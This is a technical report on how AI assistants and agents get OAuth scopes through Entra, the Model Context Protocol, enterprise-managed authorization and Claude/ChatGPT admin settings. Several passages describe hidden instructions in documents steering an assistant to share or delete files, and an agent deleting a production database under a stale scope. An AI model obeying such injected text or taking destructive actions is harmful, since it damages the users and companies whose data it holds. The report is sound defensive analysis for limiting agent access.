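When a reviewer approves a request, the approval covers every user in the tenant. Suppose one person in a company of 2,000 asks to connect a meeting assistant that reads calendars. If the administrator approves, any of the 2,000 can connect it without seeing Entra's consent screen, so colleagues who would have refused after reading that screen don't get the chance. With delegated permissions, the assistant still needs each person to sign in, and it can see only what that person can see.

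Administrator approval can also make a breach at the assistant's maker more damaging. It reduces the number of unknown apps, but it can increase the number of people who use each approved one. At Vercel, one employee's connection to Context.ai was enough to let an intruder in. If an administrator had approved Context.ai for the whole company and 300 people had connected it, the intruder might have had access to 300 tokens.

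An administrator who wants to approve an app for only some people can't use the approve button. Microsoft advises the reviewer to deny the request, set the app to accept only assigned users, assign the right people or groups, and then grant consent manually. The employee who asked will presumably get an email about the denial before getting access. Microsoft says an administrator can also consent for one person through the Graph API. Both methods take more work than approving the app for everyone, so a busy reviewer has a reason to choose the broadest option.

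Microsoft acknowledges that when a reviewer approves a request, the workflow's entry in the audit log does not identify the reviewer or the app. An organisation that wants to know later why an agent has access to everyone's calendar should keep its own record of who approved the access, for whom and for what purpose.

Even so, requiring an administrator's approval is probably the better default for mail and shared files. An employee who connects an agent to a shared folder exposes their own documents and those of colleagues, who have no say. An administrator can consider those colleagues' interests, compare the request with the agent's purpose and ask the maker for narrower permissions. This depends on reviewers having enough time. If they receive dozens of requests a week, they may start approving by reflex, as users do, and each careless approval will apply to the whole organisation.

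Microsoft also released a preview in November of a feature that gives an agent access for an approved task and removes it when the task ends (Nair, 2026, *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access*). The feature helps administrators find agents with more permissions than they need.

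## The Model Context Protocol: how a client decides which scopes to request

With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the service mostly decides which permissions an app requests, whereas the operator decides this for an ordinary Google or Microsoft app. An MCP server offers tools, such as searching files or sending messages, and an MCP client is the part of an AI application that calls them. Claude Code and Cursor can connect to servers that their developers have never seen. Their clients can't know in advance which scopes each server needs, so they take the scopes from the server.

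The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in its 28 July 2026 revision, specifies how a client decides which scopes to request. The rules build on the authorization-code flow described earlier.

### Which servers the rules cover

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), according to its official site. A server that gives weather forecasts, for example, can accept anyone. If a server requires authorization and clients reach it over HTTP, both sides should follow the OAuth rules.

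A local server, which is a program the client starts on the user's own computer, should not follow these authorization rules. It takes its credentials from its environment instead. In practice, the user often puts an API key in a configuration file, and the client passes it to the server as an environment variable.

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues published the best count so far of what remote servers require. They used FOFA and Shodan, search engines for machines connected to the internet, to collect 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 of these by hand and found only one that was not an MCP server.

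| What a client needs to reach the server's tools | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An OAuth token | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |

Among the servers that require a credential, OAuth and static keys are about equally common. But the count weights every server equally, regardless of how many people use it. Most of the open servers that the researchers looked at were tests or demonstrations, although one let anyone query more than 5,000 records from a company's customer database. Some services also appear more than once. The researchers examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely and discarded 387 as redundant. The count also leaves out servers inside company networks.

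Other studies found OAuth less often. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. That sample is much smaller and came from a different mix of sources, including package registries and MCP directories. Many of the servers were probably short-lived experiments, since 41.6% of those found in one run had disappeared three days later. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, studied the code of more than 5,200 open-source servers and found that 53% relied on long-lived static secrets and 8.5% used OAuth. Open-source code probably includes many servers meant to run locally, where the rules call for a key from the environment. For remote servers on the public internet, three in ten is the better estimate.

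### The exchange, message by message

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find the termination clause in a contract. The company keeps its files behind an MCP server at `https://mcp.files.example`, and the assistant has never connected to it.

1. **The first call.** The client sends the server a request without a token.
2. **The refusal.** The server replies with status 401, which means that the client needs to authorize. A header in the reply can give the address of the server's metadata and the scopes that the client needs:

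```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.files.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="files:read"
```

3. **Discovery.** The client fetches the metadata, which names at least one authorization server. If the header gave no address, the client tries standard locations on the same site. It then fetches the authorization server's own metadata to learn where to send the user and where to collect tokens. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), the client must reject that second document if the issuer it names is not the one the client was looking for.
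4. **Registration.** The client needs an identifier that the authorization server accepts.
5. **Consent.** The client opens the employee's browser at the authorization server for the usual sign-in and consent screen. Besides the scopes, its request contains a `resource` parameter with the address of the MCP server.
6. **The token.** If the reply that brings the authorization code names its issuer, the client must check that this is the authorization server it expected. It then exchanges the code for an access token and repeats the `resource` parameter in that request.
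7. **The call again.** The client repeats its original request with the access token attached, and attaches it to every request after that. The server checks the token and searches the contract.

In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six changes to authorization in the July revision, including the issuer check in step 6, and notes that none is a new idea in OAuth. A client may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and without the issuer check, a dishonest server could trick it into handing over an authorization code issued by an honest one.

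#### Registration

In traditional OAuth, an operator registers its application with each service beforehand. This is impractical for a client that may connect to any server, so the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) offers alternatives. A client that isn't already registered with a server should preferably identify itself with a web address. The authorization server fetches a file from that address, which lists the client's name and permitted return addresses, and shows the name on the consent screen.

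An older method, dynamic client registration, lets a client register itself on the spot. The July revision deprecates it, though 46% of the OAuth servers in the May count advertised it. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that allow it and found flaws in the registration process at 96.6%. Some servers let an anonymous user register a client with any return address. An attacker can register one with their own address, then send an employee a link to the company's real consent screen. If the employee clicks "Allow", the authorization code goes to the attacker.

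The newer method also has a weakness. The web address proves who controls the file, but many clients run on the user's computer and receive their codes there. A malicious program on the same computer can present a well-known client's address and collect the code, while the employee sees the well-known client's name. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance therefore calls for authorization servers to show where the code will go and to add a warning when it will go to the user's own computer.

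#### A token for one server

The `resource` parameter ties the token to a single MCP server. The client must send it even if the authorization server does not support it, and the MCP server must refuse any token issued for another server. If the employee also connects the assistant to a malicious recipe server, that server receives its own token, which the file server will reject. This protection depends on the authorization server applying the parameter and the file server checking that each token was issued for it.

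The parameter limits where a token works but has no effect on what the token allows there. Someone who steals the file server's token can use it there until it expires.

An MCP server also must not pass the client's token on to another service, so the many MCP servers that call other services need a second credential. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 obtained a token from another service. For example, an MCP server for Notion, a note-taking service, authorizes the client and also holds a Notion token, which it uses to call Notion's API for the user. Limiting the client's token does not limit the Notion token. If the Notion token can edit every page, only the MCP server's own checks prevent a client with read-only access from editing, and an intruder at the MCP server gets the broader token. The theft at Context.ai was of this kind, since the company held tokens for its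 users' Google accounts.

### The scope rule

In step 5, the client has to put some list of scopes in its request. The Model Context Protocol gives this order of priority:

1. If the 401 response names scopes, the client requests those.
2. If it names none, the client requests every scope in `scopes_supported`, a field in the MCP server's metadata. If the metadata has no such field, the client leaves scopes out of its request, and under OAuth the authorization server then applies a default or refuses.

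Clients "should" follow this order, which in the language of internet standards is weaker than "must". For the employee looking for a clause, the outcome depends on what the file server's developer has written:

| Scopes named in the 401 response | `scopes_supported` | What the client requests |
|---|---|---|
| `files:read` | Any list | `files:read` |
| None | `files:read` | `files:read` |
| None | `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:delete`, `files:share`, `admin` | All five |

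In the third case, an employee who wants to find a clause in a contract is asked to let the assistant delete files and administer the service. This happens because the server's developer published a complete list of scopes but left the scopes out of the 401 response. Neither the employee nor the assistant's operator chose these permissions.

In the Model Context Protocol, `scopes_supported` is meant to contain only the scopes that basic functions need, with the client requesting more later. But a developer filling in a field called "scopes supported" will naturally list every scope the server supports. The protocol's guidance puts this first among its common mistakes, ahead of catch-all scopes such as `*` and `full-access`. According to the guidance, someone who steals a broad token can use high-risk tools immediately, and users may abandon a consent screen when the client requests too much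 access.

The same guidance justifies the fallback on the grounds that a general-purpose client has no information about what a service's scopes mean, so it requests them all and leaves the authorization server and the user to decide which to grant. This works if the consent screen has a checkbox for each scope. If the screen is all-or-nothing, the employee must either grant administrator rights or give up on the contract.

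Some authorization software helps developers avoid the problem. Clerk's *Custom OAuth scopes* (2026) describes separate settings for the scopes each application may have and the scopes the metadata advertises, so a service can support `files:delete` without advertising it to every new application. Developers still have to choose scopes carefully; one of Clerk's four samples is `mcp_all`. MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude* advises publishing a minimal default set and naming any further scope when a call needs it.

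The authorization server can also refuse an excessive request. *Fix*, a help page from the code-search company Sourcegraph, explains why older versions of OpenAI's Codex could not connect to Sourcegraph's MCP server. Codex requested a scope called `user:all`, but Sourcegraph allows only the `mcp` scope for clients that register themselves. The user got an error message instead of a connection. This is safer than issuing an over-broad token, but OAuth would also have let the server issue a token for only the `mcp` scope.

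### Step-up authorization

A client that starts with few scopes will eventually need another. If the employee now asks the assistant to correct a date in the contract, the server should refuse with status 403, because the token covers only `files:read`. The response header contains the error `insufficient_scope` and the scope the call needs, `files:write`.

The client adds the new scope to those it has already requested, sends the employee back to the authorization server for consent, gets a new token and tries the call again. The MCP term for this is step-up authorization. If the call still fails after a few attempts, the client should give up.

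If C is the set of scopes in the server's challenge, the client's next request is

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ C

The employee's session, with a third task added, then goes as follows.

- The employee asks for the termination clause. The 401 response names `files:read`, so S₀ = {files:read}.
- The employee asks for the date to be corrected. The 403 response names `files:write`, so S₁ = {files:read} ∪ {files:write} = {files:read, files:write}.
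- The employee asks the assistant to send the client's lawyer a link to the contract. The 403 response names `files:share`, so S₂ = {files:read, files:write} ∪ {files:share} = {files:read, files:write, files:share}.

If the employee next asks a question about a different contract, the assistant needs only `files:read` but calls the server with a token for all three scopes. An instruction hidden in that second contract could lead the assistant to share files with a stranger, and the server would accept the call.

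The employee saw three consent screens. MCP leaves their design to the authorization server, so the third screen might show all three scopes or only the new one.

The server decides how much to request at each step. The guidance allows it to name only the scopes the call needs, but recommends adding related scopes that are commonly used together, to reduce prompts. It also permits adding scopes the server expects the client to need soon. A server that did this could ask for `files:share` when the employee corrects a date, which is hard to reconcile with the guidance's advice to keep challenges precise.

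The formula in the rules also uses the scopes that the client previously *requested*, which may include scopes that the user refused. If the employee refuses `files:share` and later needs `files:delete`, a client that follows the formula will request `files:share` again. Another passage in the rules refers to previously *granted* scopes, which would avoid this. Under the guidance, clients should remember recent refusals to avoid asking repeatedly, but a client's developer has to decide how long a refusal lasts.

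### Do scopes only accumulate?

tianpan.co's *The OAuth Scope Your Agent Acquired Across Chained Tool Calls* objects that step-up turns a series of small approvals into broad access that nobody decided to give. Its example is an agent that makes eleven tool calls and goes through three step-ups. By the end it has read and write access to half the user's account, while the user remembers clicking "Authorize" once. The example is invented, and a user who went through three step-ups should have seen more than one consent screen. But each screen asks about the next action, and none of them asks whether the agent should still have everything it was given before.

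The reply is that the alternative is worse, and a software engineer has tried it. Soormally, in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, describes adding separate scopes for each tool to an MCP server made by WunderGraph, a company that sells software for managing APIs. Reading the list of employees required `employees:read`, and updating an employee's mood required `employees:write`. Soormally tested the server with an example client from MCP's own TypeScript software kit. The client replaced its old scopes with the new ones at each step:

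{employees:read} → {employees:write} → {employees:read} → …

Each new token lacked the scope that the next request needed, so the browser kept opening for consent without end.

MCP's earlier rules had tried to prevent this by having the server repeat the client's existing scopes in each challenge. Soormally argued that the client should keep track of those scopes instead. It already has a record of them, while the server would have to inspect each client's token before it could write a refusal. The July revision adopts this division of labour, so the server lists the scopes a call needs and the client combines them with those it already has.

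Soormally's loop shows that a client with a single token should not drop scopes it is about to need. MCP's rules describe only one growing set of scopes, but a client could instead keep the {files:read} token for reading and use a second token for writing or sharing. An injected instruction could still make the client use the stronger token, but a leak of the token it routinely uses would expose less.

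Even so, step-up is an improvement on requesting everything at the start. The employee's assistant never has more access than the full list would have given it, and someone who only reads contracts never grants more than `files:read`. The harder problem has been getting clients to support it. According to WunderGraph, as of April 2026 most MCP clients, including Claude Code, did not request new scopes after a 403 response. A post on Cursor's forum, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, reports that Cursor displayed the error but seemed to require a full logout before the user could consent again. One workaround WunderGraph suggests is to name all the required scopes in the first 401 response, which brings back the broad token. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has since added support for the July revision, but a developer who relies on step-up should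 still test it with each client that customers use.

### What would narrow the token again

A client with a refresh token can get a new access token when the old one expires, so expiry alone does not end its access. MCP servers should not include `offline_access`, the scope for refresh tokens, in their challenges or scope lists. The client may add it to its request if the authorization server supports it, and the authorization server decides whether to issue a refresh token.

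A client can, however, request fewer scopes when it refreshes its access token. After sending the link, the assistant could obtain an access token for {files:read} alone, and a thief who copied that token could only read files. The grant would still cover all three scopes, so a thief with the refresh token could obtain an access token for all of them.

The authorization server could also leave `files:share` out of later tokens, even if the client requests it. The next attempt to share a file would then produce a 403 response and a new consent screen. A company might accept that extra prompt for sharing files, which sends them outside the company, but not for reading them.

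Revoking the grant removes every scope, and the client starts again from the server's first challenge. The client must also clear its record of the scopes it has requested, or it will request them all again at its first step-up.

All of these measures need someone to decide when a task is over, and nothing in the exchange between client and server indicates this. Two research systems discussed later in this report, MiniScope and PAuth, instead work out the permissions for each task.

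### Agents that work while nobody is there

Step-up authorization for a user's agent requires the user to approve the new scope on a consent screen. If the assistant is checking contracts at three in the morning and finds that it needs `files:write`, it can't click "Allow" itself, and it shouldn't be able to, so the task either waits for the user or fails.

In Claude Code, for example, if a remote server disconnects during a run without an interactive terminal and requires the user to sign in again, the program stops trying to reconnect and continues without that server's tools. A developer who has built an agent with Anthropic's software development kit sees the server's status as `needs-auth`. Somebody then has to sign in from a command line and either restart the run or reconnect the server. Unless the developer checks for this status, a scheduled job can finish without doing the work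 that needed those tools.

If the job is predictable, the simplest solution is to request its scopes while the user is present. An agent that corrects dates every night can request {files:read, files:write} on the day the employee sets it up, and use a refresh token after that. If the work is less predictable, the operator will be tempted to request every scope the agent might need.

The Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* describes an extension, based on the client-credentials grant, for jobs that belong to no particular user. The agent identifies itself to the authorization server with a secret or, preferably, a statement signed with its private key. The signed statement soon expires, after five minutes in one code sample, whereas a leaked secret works until someone replaces it.

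After a 403 response, an agent of this kind may request more scopes or give up at once. Requesting more helps only if whoever registered the agent has already allowed the additional scope. The agent's maximum access is therefore fixed in advance, which suits an unattended job. But the token isn't tied to a user, so U drops out of the intersection, as it does with a shared API key.

The extension is never active by default, and few people can use it with a ready-made assistant. Zuplo, which sells software for managing APIs, reports that the extension is still a draft, that MCP's own compatibility list includes no client that supports it, and that neither ChatGPT nor Claude allows this type of access. For now, the extension is mainly useful to companies that write their own agents.

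An unattended agent can also have too much permission, which step-up does not address. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) describes an agent calling the tool `delete_production_database` with an `admin:write` scope its user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and covers the call, so the server proceeds. MCP has a standard way for a server to report that a token lacks a scope, but no standard way to request confirmation that a person is still there. Using a 403 response for that purpose would prompt the agent to seek even more access.

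WorkOS, which sells sign-in software for such cases, recommends a separate approval. The server pauses the call and sends the user to a web page, where they sign in again and see the exact action the agent has requested. The approval works once, for that user and that action, and soon expires. An agent with approval to delete a test database could not use it to delete the production one. The assistant could prepare its corrections overnight and leave them for the employee to approve in the morning.

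## Enterprise-Managed Authorization: replacing the user's consent with company policy

On 18 June 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol declared Enterprise-Managed Authorization stable. This optional extension removes consent screens for employees. An administrator decides in advance which AI applications may connect to which MCP servers, and an employee who signs in to one of those applications finds its connections already set up. Everyone else still goes through the consent flow described in the previous section.

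Parecki (2025), in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*, proposed the extension a year earlier. He works on identity standards at Okta, which became the first identity provider to support it. The Model Context Protocol's launch announcement lists three complaints about asking each user for consent:

- Every employee has to authorize every server separately, so a new member of staff spends time connecting one service after another.
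- The security team cannot enforce a consistent policy, because access is whatever each person approved, and no central record of it exists.
- Work and personal accounts get mixed up. An employee can connect a personal account to a work tool, and company documents may then end up in it.

The first clients to support the extension were Anthropic's Claude products, including Claude Code, and Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code. Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase supported it on their servers. By November, Anthropic had added Datadog, Notion and Slack to its list of connectors and made the feature generally available to organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans. Okta was still the only outside identity provider that Claude supported. According to *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* (Tabata and Obuchi, 2026), Keycloak, an open-source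 alternative, has experimental support, but the project advises against using it in production.

Okta named more than 25 early adopters in June, including Cursor, Cloudflare and Zoom. Keycloak was also on the list, so being listed does not mean that companies can rely on a product yet. A connection works only if the identity provider, the client and the service all support the extension.

### From sign-in to access token

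*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes the mechanism under the name Cross App Access, which is also Okta's name for its product. Many companies already have staff sign in to the assistant and the file service through the same identity provider, so both products rely on that provider to establish who someone is. The mechanism builds on this arrangement.

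Suppose the employee from the previous section asks the assistant about a contract, and the company has switched to the new method.

1. The employee signs in to the assistant through the company's identity provider. The assistant receives an ID token, a signed statement of who signed in.
2. The assistant calls the file server without an access token, gets the usual 401 response and looks up the server's authorization server.
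3. The assistant sends the ID token to the identity provider and asks for permission to use the file service, naming the scopes it wants.
4. The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token to this assistant, then applies the company's policy. The policy can depend on the employee's department or role, the assistant, the service and the scopes. If the policy allows the connection, the provider returns a signed statement called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG.
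5. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to the file service's authorization server.
6. That server checks the ID-JAG and issues an access token.
7. The assistant repeats its call with the access token.

The employee's browser plays no part after step 1. Steps 3 and 4 are a token exchange, a standard OAuth procedure in which a client hands in one token and gets back another for a different purpose. The assistant cannot use the ID token at the file service, because the provider issued it for the assistant alone. The ID-JAG is for the file service's authorization server and contains something like this:

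```json
{
  "iss": "https://company.idp.example",
  "sub": "employee-2291",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "aud": "https://auth.files.example/",
  "resource": "https://mcp.files.example/",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "jti": "c41e07",
  "iat": 1780000000,
  "exp": 1780000300
}
```

The first three fields identify the provider, the employee and the assistant. The next two identify the authorization server that may accept the ID-JAG and the MCP server that the assistant is trying to reach. This ID-JAG expires after 300 seconds, a lifetime that also appears in the draft, which sets no maximum. The MCP server would reject an ID-JAG sent in place of an access token.

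The extension is stable, but the ID-JAG format still belongs to a draft, so details may change.

### What the service checks

Anthropic gives developers nine checks to run on each ID-JAG before they issue a token. The authorization server has to confirm that:

- the ID-JAG comes from the identity provider that this particular customer registered, and the signature matches that provider's published keys;
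- it is an ID-JAG and not some other kind of token;
- it names this authorization server as its recipient;
- it names the same client that is now presenting it;
- it identifies a user;
- it has not expired;
- nobody has used it before.

Sources disagree about the last check, which is whether an ID-JAG has already been used. The draft lets a client present the same ID-JAG again to replace an expired access token, and WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) warns that enforcing single use will break clients. Anthropic tells services to enforce it, which works with Claude because Claude fetches a new ID-JAG whenever it needs a new access token. Single use gives better protection against a stolen ID-JAG, but a service with several clients should test each of them before enforcing it.

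The server must also match the employee to an account. This can be difficult because the file service may have no record of the provider's identifier for that person, and the person's email address may already belong to an account with a different identifier. A wrong match would give the assistant access to somebody else's files. The draft leaves much of this matching to the service, and WorkOS expects account-takeover bugs to arise in this matching.

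### Who fixes the scopes

Three parties can reduce the scopes before the assistant receives its token, and the employee is not one of them.

| Stage | Who decides | Scopes in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Request (S) | The client. Claude lets an administrator limit what it requests | read, write, share |
| ID-JAG (P) | The identity provider, under the administrator's policy | read, write |
| Access token (L) | The service, under its own rules | read |

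If S is what the client requests, P what the company's policy allows and L what the service's own rules allow, the granted scopes are

G = S ∩ P ∩ L = {read, write, share} ∩ {read, write} ∩ {read} = {read}

The service can grant less access than the policy allows. Atlassian, for example, still decides whether to narrow the scopes and whether the employee may use the resource at all. If an ID-JAG contains no scopes, the service has to choose them itself.

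The employee's rights in the service still apply. When Notion accepts a managed connection, Claude gets the access that the employee already has in Notion, and Notion checks that access on every request. The agent therefore can't do more than the employee can, but that is still much more access than it needs to read a single page. Aptible's *MCP's new enterprise auth solves the easy problem* argues that agents should have less access than the people who created them, but the extension doesn't require this.

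An administrator can set a scope list in two places, Claude's settings and the identity provider. The list in Claude's settings only determines which scopes Claude requests, so an administrator who wants a firm limit should set it at the identity provider, where it binds the client even if a fault or an intruder makes it request more.

### 500 employees and 12 servers

A company with 500 employees and 12 MCP servers could face

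500 × 12 = 6,000

separate consent decisions, a count that AI Beat (2026) also uses. It assumes that everyone connects everything, so the real number would be lower, although each step-up to a new scope would add more screens.

With one policy per server, the administrator makes 12 decisions, or 12 × 5 = 60 if each of five departments needs its own rules. The company must also set up the connections. According to Notion's instructions, this takes an Okta administrator, a Notion owner and a Claude administrator. If all 12 services were similar, there would be 12 × 3 = 36 one-time configuration tasks, which is still far less work than 6,000 decisions. An engineer at the finance company Ramp, quoted in Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, reports connecting 2,000 employees through Okta with no extra steps for them.

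Suppose the administrator gets one policy wrong. According to Okta's *Configure AI agent-to-app with XAA*, an administrator can let an agent request any of a service's scopes, only the listed scopes, or all except the listed ones. The file server has four scopes, for reading, writing, sharing and deleting. All 500 employees need the assistant to read files, and 40 people in the legal department also need it to write.

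| Policy | Permissions granted |
|---|---|
| What the work requires | 500 + 40 = 540 |
| "Allow any scope" | 500 × 4 = 2,000 |
| Excess | 1,460 |

Here a permission means one scope for one employee, and the count assumes that the client requests every scope and the service grants them all. The "any scope" setting also covers scopes that the service adds later. If the file service added `files:export` next year, the total could rise to 2,500 without anyone at the company approving the new scope.

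Each assistant could still do only what its employee is allowed to do. But most employees can delete something, and an instruction hidden in a document could lead any of the 500 assistants to delete it.

With individual consent, if 100 of the 500 employees had refused the delete scope, the assistant could have deleted files for only the other 400. But they would have needed a consent screen with a separate checkbox for deletion, and the studies described earlier found that people approve many actions they never asked for. A mistake in central policy affects more employees but is easier to fix, because the administrator can remove the delete scope from one rule instead of finding and correcting up to 500 individual grants.

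### Revocation and audit

When an administrator revokes a person's access at the identity provider, clients can't get new access tokens for that person, but a service will normally accept a token it has already issued until it expires. Access therefore doesn't always end immediately in every client, as the Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* says it does. Notion warns that an active connection can last up to eight hours after an administrator removes someone in Okta. To end access sooner, a Notion administrator has to disconnect the person in Notion as well. The access token in the draft's example lasts 86,400 seconds, a full day.

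Shorter-lived tokens would narrow this gap. The draft also advises services not to issue refresh tokens in exchange for an ID-JAG, so the client has to return to the identity provider, which applies the current policy each time. Anthropic points out that companies can use short lifetimes without inconveniencing employees, because the renewal doesn't involve them.

There may be a cost in licences. Okta's ordinary sign-on plan allows 250 ID-JAGs per user, per service, per month. If each access token lasts an hour and an employee uses the assistant throughout an eight-hour day, a month of 22 working days takes

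8 × 22 = 176

With half-hour tokens, an agent needs 352 ID-JAGs a month for one service. An agent that works around the clock with hourly tokens needs about 720. For either setup, a company has to buy Okta's separate product for AI agents.

The audit record also improves, because the administrator can see in one place who has been able to connect which application to which service. However, the identity provider takes no part in the calls that follow. Its log can show that an employee's assistant received a token for the file service at nine o'clock, but it can't show that the assistant deleted 30 files at ten. Companies still need the service's own logs to see those actions. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* makes the same distinction between controlling a connection and controlling individual actions.

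Those logs may not identify the agent precisely. The ID-JAG names the employee and the client application. The draft reserves an optional field for a separate actor, such as a specific agent within that application, but does not define how to verify it.

### Replacing broader credentials

Supabase is the clearest case of central policy narrowing access. Previously, only the owner of a Supabase organisation could authorize the connection to Claude (Kilic and gregnr, 2026, *Enterprise-managed auth for the Supabase MCP server*). Supabase's head of security, quoted by Anthropic, says the alternative was to give everyone on the team personal access tokens, all of which then carried full access. With the extension, a developer with a read-only role in Supabase can connect Claude with that role, and nobody needs an owner's rights or a copied token.

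Central policy can also keep personal accounts out of work tools, because the employee no longer chooses an account on a sign-in page. In Claude, an administrator has to turn on an extra setting that requires a connector to use only the identity provider. If the administrator leaves browser sign-in on, Claude tries the identity provider first and, if that fails, asks the employee to sign in individually. Anthropic presents this fallback as a way to keep people working when the identity provider has a problem. If a refusal under company policy also counts as a failure, an excluded employee might still get in, so an administrator should test the setting with an excluded account.

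Employees can also add personal connectors for services that the company has not provided, and the company's policy does not cover these connectors.

### Can the employee still refuse?

A consent screen gives the user a chance to notice something odd and decline. WorkOS, which sells software for this extension, acknowledges the loss of that chance as a drawback but thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile for companies. For example, a personnel officer may have access to disciplinary records. Under the ordinary flow, she could use the assistant for email and leave the file server unconnected. With a managed connection, the assistant can read whatever she can read from the day the company turns it on, and the administrator who approved it may not know what is in her folders.

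Her remaining choices depend on the products. Notion's instructions explain how administrators can disconnect a member, but don't mention an approval screen or a choice of scopes for the member. Zapier describes a switch that turns an ordinary Claude connector on or off within a conversation. If she has the same switch for a managed connector, she can keep the file tools out of a conversation, but the token would keep all its scopes.

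A company can leave some of the decision to the employee. In Claude, an administrator can choose, for each custom role and each connector, whether members connect through the identity provider or sign in individually. Okta's *Configure resource apps* describes a method called Brokered Consent, in which an administrator configures the connection and the employee still has to agree to it. This method would suit personnel files or a mailbox better than automatic connection, but a consent screen probably adds little for a design tool or a task list.

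The identity provider also doesn't approve individual actions. It can require the employee to sign in again before it issues an ID-JAG, but that shows only that she is present, not that she wants a file deleted. Automatic connection may even make step-up less visible. If the file server requires `files:write` and company policy already allows it, the client could get the broader token without showing her anything.

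### Dependence on the identity provider

Every managed connection relies on the identity provider. If it goes down, clients cannot replace access tokens that expire, and the assistant loses its tools sooner if the tokens are short-lived. Someone who takes over an administrator's account at the provider can change the policy for all 12 services at once. Part of this risk already exists, because staff sign in to the same services through the provider, and an intruder who controls it could often sign in as them.

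The client also becomes a more valuable target. At Context.ai, the intruder is thought to have stolen tokens that already worked at Google. A client that uses the extension holds shorter-lived access tokens, but it may also keep a refresh token from the customer's identity provider, which lets it request an ID-JAG for every service the policy allows. An intruder who obtained both this refresh token and the client's own credentials could make the same requests until the customer blocked the client, though the customer could do that in a single place.

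For this reason, the draft recommends the method only for confidential clients, meaning applications that can keep a secret, such as a program on the operator's servers. Other applications should continue to send users to a consent screen. Okta, however, has a registration option for clients without a secret and recommends it for coding agents that run on a user's computer. Malicious software on that computer might copy the employee's sign-in token and pose as the agent, and no consent screen would appear to alert the employee.

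Anthropic is beta-testing a version that needs no outside identity provider. Anthropic signs the assertion, and the customer tells each service to trust a web address that belongs to the customer's Claude organisation. The assertion confirms that the user is a current member of that organisation. It contains no group information and may omit scopes, so the service has less information to use in its own access rules. Small companies without Okta could use this version, but Anthropic would then be vouching for the same user on whose behalf its own product requests access, whereas in the original design a separate identity provider decides whether to issue the assertion.

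## Claude and ChatGPT: an administrator's switches and a user's token

In a company without central sign-in, employees connect Claude and ChatGPT to outside services with their own accounts. Anthropic calls these connections connectors, and OpenAI calls them apps. On both products' business plans, an administrator decides which connections are available and what the product may do through them. The employee grants scopes on the service's consent screen. Changing one of these decisions does not automatically change the other, so the two can conflict.

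### Who enables a connection and whose account it uses

On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an Owner (a senior administrator) has to enable a connector before members can use it. Anthropic says that enabling it doesn't give anyone access to data. Each member still has to sign in to the service, and Claude can then access only what that member can. The exception is a custom connector with a shared credential, which lets Claude access whatever that credential allows.

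According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, apps are on by default in ChatGPT Business. New Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set of apps, and other new apps generally stay off until an administrator enables them. Users typically sign in with their own accounts, though some apps use a single connection that an administrator manages.

| | Claude Team and Enterprise | ChatGPT Business | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
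|---|---|---|---|
| What is on at first | Nothing until an Owner enables it | Apps | A selected set of apps |
| Who usually signs in | Each member | Each member | Each member |
| Can an administrator allow only reading? | Yes, tool by tool | Yes, if the app has action controls | Yes, if the app has action controls |
| Can access differ by role? | On Enterprise | No | Yes |
| Can a member exceed the administrator's limit? | No | No | No |

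### What administrators can restrict

In Claude, an Owner sets each tool, or a whole category such as tools that write and delete, to Always allow, Needs approval or Blocked. The Owner could let Claude search everyone's mail but block it from sending any. Members cannot loosen these settings but can restrict Claude further, for instance by switching a connector off for one conversation.

ChatGPT has separate settings for what an app can do and when ChatGPT must ask first. An administrator can enable an app's read actions and leave its write actions off. The administrator also chooses whether to enable all actions that the app's developer adds later, only those that read, or none. If a company disables every write action but chooses "Enable all new actions", ChatGPT could still write to the service after an update adds a new write action. Some apps have no action controls, so the administrator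 has to accept or refuse the whole app.

On Claude's Enterprise plan, an Owner can also set different levels for different roles, such as engineers and contractors. Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* explains how the levels combine. If a member has two roles, the more permissive one applies, but neither can exceed the organisation's own setting. With the levels in the order Blocked < Needs approval < Always allow, a member's level for a tool is

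min(organisation, max(role 1, role 2))

Suppose the organisation sets a file-editing tool to Needs approval. The contractor role blocks it, but the general staff role has it at Always allow. For a contractor with both roles,

min(Needs approval, max(Blocked, Always allow)) = Needs approval

The contractor can edit files, though Claude will ask each time. Claude's settings show a warning when roles conflict like this. An Owner who tests the tool from their own account may miss the problem, because custom roles don't apply to Owners.

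New roles start at "Needs approval" for every connector. Roles that existed before Anthropic enabled these controls start at "Always allow", so only the organisation's setting limits them until someone changes those roles. Anyone whose role can manage identity and access can give that role an Owner's administrative rights, so the organisation's setting does not firmly limit that person.

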